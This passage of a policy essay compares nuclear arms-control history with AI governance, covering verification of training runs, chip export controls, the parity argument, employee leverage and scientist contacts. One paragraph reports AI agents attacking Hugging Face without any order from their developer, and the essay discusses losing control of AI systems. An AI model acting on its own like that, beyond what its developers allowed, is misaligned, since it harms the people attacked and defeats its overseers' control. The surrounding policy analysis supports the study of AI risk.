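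Knowing exactly what a developer had trained would not show whether the model was dangerous. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. The two looked the same from outside but carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this case to argue that AI has no comparable measurement that experts everywhere would accept. Testers of OpenAI's Astra could not agree that it was safe, even with the company's cooperation. A treaty can therefore limit the size of a training run much more easily than it can forbid a dangerous model.

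Researchers disagree about how much this matters. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), some doubt that AI agreements can be verified as well as nuclear ones. Mauricio Baker, who later led the work on the six methods, argued in 2023 that the difficulties could be no worse than those nuclear inspectors overcame, if treaties dealt with chips and people developed the methods in advance. His argument seems right for large training runs but too hopeful for small ones.

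### Who would give up what first

The politics of an AI slowdown look much like those of nuclear control in 1946, because a freeze that applied equally to every country would preserve the American lead. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* compares China's reaction to the recent calls for a slowdown with the Soviet reaction to the Baruch Plan, which the Soviets saw as an attempt to lock in an American advantage.

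Control of chips is currently a weapon in the competition. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the American rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. Researchers at Fudan University complained of "one-way transparency" in an earlier American proposal, which would have made large foreign buyers disclose what their data centres were for. Wallace had made almost the same complaint about Baruch's demand for a survey of Soviet uranium.

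American controls may still help a later treaty. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that tools for catching smugglers could later be used to monitor an international agreement, and that export rules are a good place to test them. But tighter controls also give China more reason to make its own chips and machines. If it succeeds, the few factories that all these treaties rely on will no longer be enough. Brookings has published the view that further restrictions would do little except isolate American companies. Feith's production figures suggest that China is still far from replacing what it cannot buy, so there are probably some years left to reach an agreement based on chips.

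Countries without advanced AI would also need a reason to join. Panda recalls that the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states without the bomb peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. He thinks a similar bargain for AI will be hard to find. The American government does not currently want one. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in November he opposed global regulation that could control or restrain AI.

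Of the proposals from 1946, controlling the scarce input has the best technical prospects today, because so few factories make AI chips. It would work for large projects and for a limited time. It would not settle the order in which countries make concessions, and better sensors designed by researchers are unlikely to settle that either.

### Parity when nobody is in control

The parity argument, which Sakharov used to explain his work on the hydrogen bomb, holds only if each side can retaliate, fear of retaliation restrains those who might attack, and both sides control their own weapons. Cold War leaders mostly met these conditions.

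The argument that parity deters attack does fit some dangers from AI. If two governments can each damage the other's power grid with AI-driven hacking, both may hesitate to attack. But nuclear parity was stable partly because a country that could still destroy its enemy after any attack gained little from more bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point in AI where further advances would bring little gain. A country slightly behind might fear that it was about to fall behind permanently, and if it were attacked, it might not know who was responsible.

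The deterrence argument fails when the danger is that people lose control of their own systems. Deterrence works on people who can give or refuse an order. *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, in The Nation, observes that in the nuclear age someone always had to give the order, and that on a few important occasions someone refused. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without an order from anyone at OpenAI, and no threat of retaliation would have stopped them.

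A rival with the same technology also adds a second place where an accident can happen. As in the earlier spy example, let *p* be the yearly chance of an attack that parity would prevent, and *q* the yearly chance of comparable harm because the rival is armed. Let *a* be the yearly chance that any one developer loses control. The total risk is about *p + a* with one developer and *q + 2a* with two, so parity helps only if *p − q* is greater than *a*. If competition makes both developers careless and raises each developer's yearly risk to *b*, parity helps only if *p − q* is greater than *2b − a*.

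Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 2 per cent, *q* is 1 per cent and *a* is 1 per cent. The total risk is then 3 per cent a year with or without the rival. If racing doubles each developer's chance of an accident to 2 per cent, the total with two developers rises to 5 per cent. Hall had to consider only *p* and *q*, but anyone who passed a model to a rival for the sake of balance would have to believe that this would reduce the risk of attack by more than it increased the risk of accidents.

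Publishing a model for everyone is even harder to defend on grounds of parity, because it gives criminals the same abilities, and nobody can deter criminals they can't find. There are other reasons to publish models, such as helping researchers and small companies.

The fear of monopoly behind the parity argument is still a serious concern, and many AI researchers do not want one company or government to control the most powerful AI. But evaluators, courts and legislatures can limit a monopoly without creating a second dangerous project. Losing control of AI would hurt both countries, so each has a selfish reason to want the other's developers to be careful. The parity argument called for arming the other side, but this shared danger is a reason to help it with safety instead. Baker and colleagues count on such dangers to make rivals cooperate.

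### Influence from inside

Bethe and Oppenheimer both hoped to influence weapons policy by staying close to the government, and many AI researchers give a similar reason for staying at companies they worry are moving too fast. The reasoning is that leaders listen to people who do useful work, that insiders keep their own judgment, and that anyone who left would be replaced by someone less careful. During the Cold War, insiders sometimes won a particular measure but rarely changed what leaders wanted.

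Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, writes that the Manhattan Project's scientists foresaw the risks but "felt impotent". An opinion piece in Common Dreams takes nearly the opposite view, that scientists have considerable power and therefore a heavy responsibility. It argues that American memory flatters the atomic scientists by dwelling on the righteousness of their cause. The piece is a polemic that compares AI executives to the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, but a good deal of evidence supports it. Almost nobody left Los Alamos when the German threat ended, most voters in the Chicago poll accepted full use of the bomb as a last resort, and the protests mostly came when the work was nearly finished.

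The atomic scientists had much more influence when they urged governments to build than when they urged restraint. Physicists helped to persuade two governments to start a bomb programme, but four years later they could not get a petition to the president. AI researchers should expect the same. A company will readily listen to an employee who explains how to make a model better, and the employee can easily feel that this attention is influence over how the company uses the model.

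AI staff have one advantage over the physicists in that their employers badly need them. Groves could rely on the war, the draft and an enormous workforce, most of whom did not know what they were making. A frontier company depends on a few thousand people whom its competitors would gladly hire. Google's staff used this power in 2018 to get the company to drop a military contract. Since then, AI employees have mostly made requests, and few groups have threatened to stop work.

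That power may not last, because a company loses less when people leave as models take over research. If half the researchers walked out while people accounted for 80 per cent of the company's progress, it would slow by 40 per cent. If people accounted for only 20 per cent, it would slow by 10 per cent, which managers might accept.

This arithmetic depends on the work of people and models being interchangeable, and for a while it may not be. If models write nearly all the code but only people can choose good experiments and notice when results are wrong, the company cannot do without those people, and each of them becomes more valuable. The staff's power could therefore rise before it collapses. Nobody can say when the collapse will come, so employees who wait to use their power risk losing it first.

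Automation would also weaken the checks that are closest to ready. Whistleblowing and interviews depend on many people knowing what a company or government is doing and being willing to talk. Baker and colleagues note that how well these checks work depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A secret project that once needed a thousand engineers might need fifty, all chosen for their discretion. Every other part of the verification scheme would then have to work better.

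Employees could use their present power to secure safeguards that will last after they lose it, such as a legal right to warn regulators, permanent access for outside evaluators, or published conditions under which the company will stop. Some of this has begun. Zaidi and Dafoe also advise technical experts to study politics and find allies, because they may do more good by shaping political debate than by doing slightly more science. Oppenheimer's group, for example, had a good technical plan but no effective response when Truman handed it to Baruch.

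The argument for staying to have influence is sound for people who have a specific change in mind and some means of achieving it. It is much weaker as a general reason for staying in a well-paid job, since anyone can use it as an excuse and an employee with valuable shares has a financial reason to believe it. Rotblat had a condition for leaving, the end of the German threat, and he acted on it. A researcher who cannot name such a condition is probably not staying for the sake of influence.

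### Contacts that prepare a treaty

The physicists who met at Pugwash hoped that private talks between rivals would lead to agreements. For this to work, they needed people with access to their governments, useful ideas, leaders who would eventually want a deal, and enough time. The contacts helped most when a leader already wanted an agreement but didn't know how to reach one.

AI scientists have the access, since government advisers from both sides attend the meetings, but they may not have the time. The test ban came six years after the first Pugwash conference, and the ABM Treaty eight years after the Americans first raised missile defence with their Soviet colleagues. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, almost 25 years after Hiroshima. The staff who signed the July letter thought their companies might already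 be close to automating AI research.

Governments have moved faster on the simplest measures for AI than they did for nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima. The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents less than three years after scientists from the two countries first met to discuss extreme risks. But a channel for warnings is much easier for governments to accept than a limit. After Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, little else followed until 2026.

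Homeland Security News Wire points out that nuclear cooperation came only after years of accidents and near-misses, and doubts that international agreement can solve AI's safety problems at all. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful that a shock can lead to cooperation, citing the cooperation that followed the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of September 2001. A shock can also make rivals less willing to cooperate. Because of the spy scare of February 1946, international control lost much of its American support. An October 1945 editorial, recalled in The Nation, had already noted that "the immediate fears of a possible foe" outweighed the more distant fear of the bomb. An AI accident that frightened both governments might lead them to cooperate, but would probably drive them further apart if either blamed the other.

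Scientists can have a method ready before a crisis, even though they cannot control which kind comes. Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists meeting did not believe that anyone could copy the whole nuclear regime for AI. They preferred to begin with regular expert talks, shared testing practices and narrow agreements on the most dangerous uses. The argument for contacts carries over in this limited form. Meetings that produce only statements of concern are too slow, because governments already have many such statements.

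Technical work on verification would be more useful. Scientists helped develop the monitoring that detected the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, and in 1986 a few seismologists showed that foreigners could run instruments beside a secret Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. An AI counterpart might be a joint trial of monitoring devices at one small data centre in each country, with both centres running harmless programs. As in Kazakhstan, the two governments would have to give permission but would not first have to agree on a limit.
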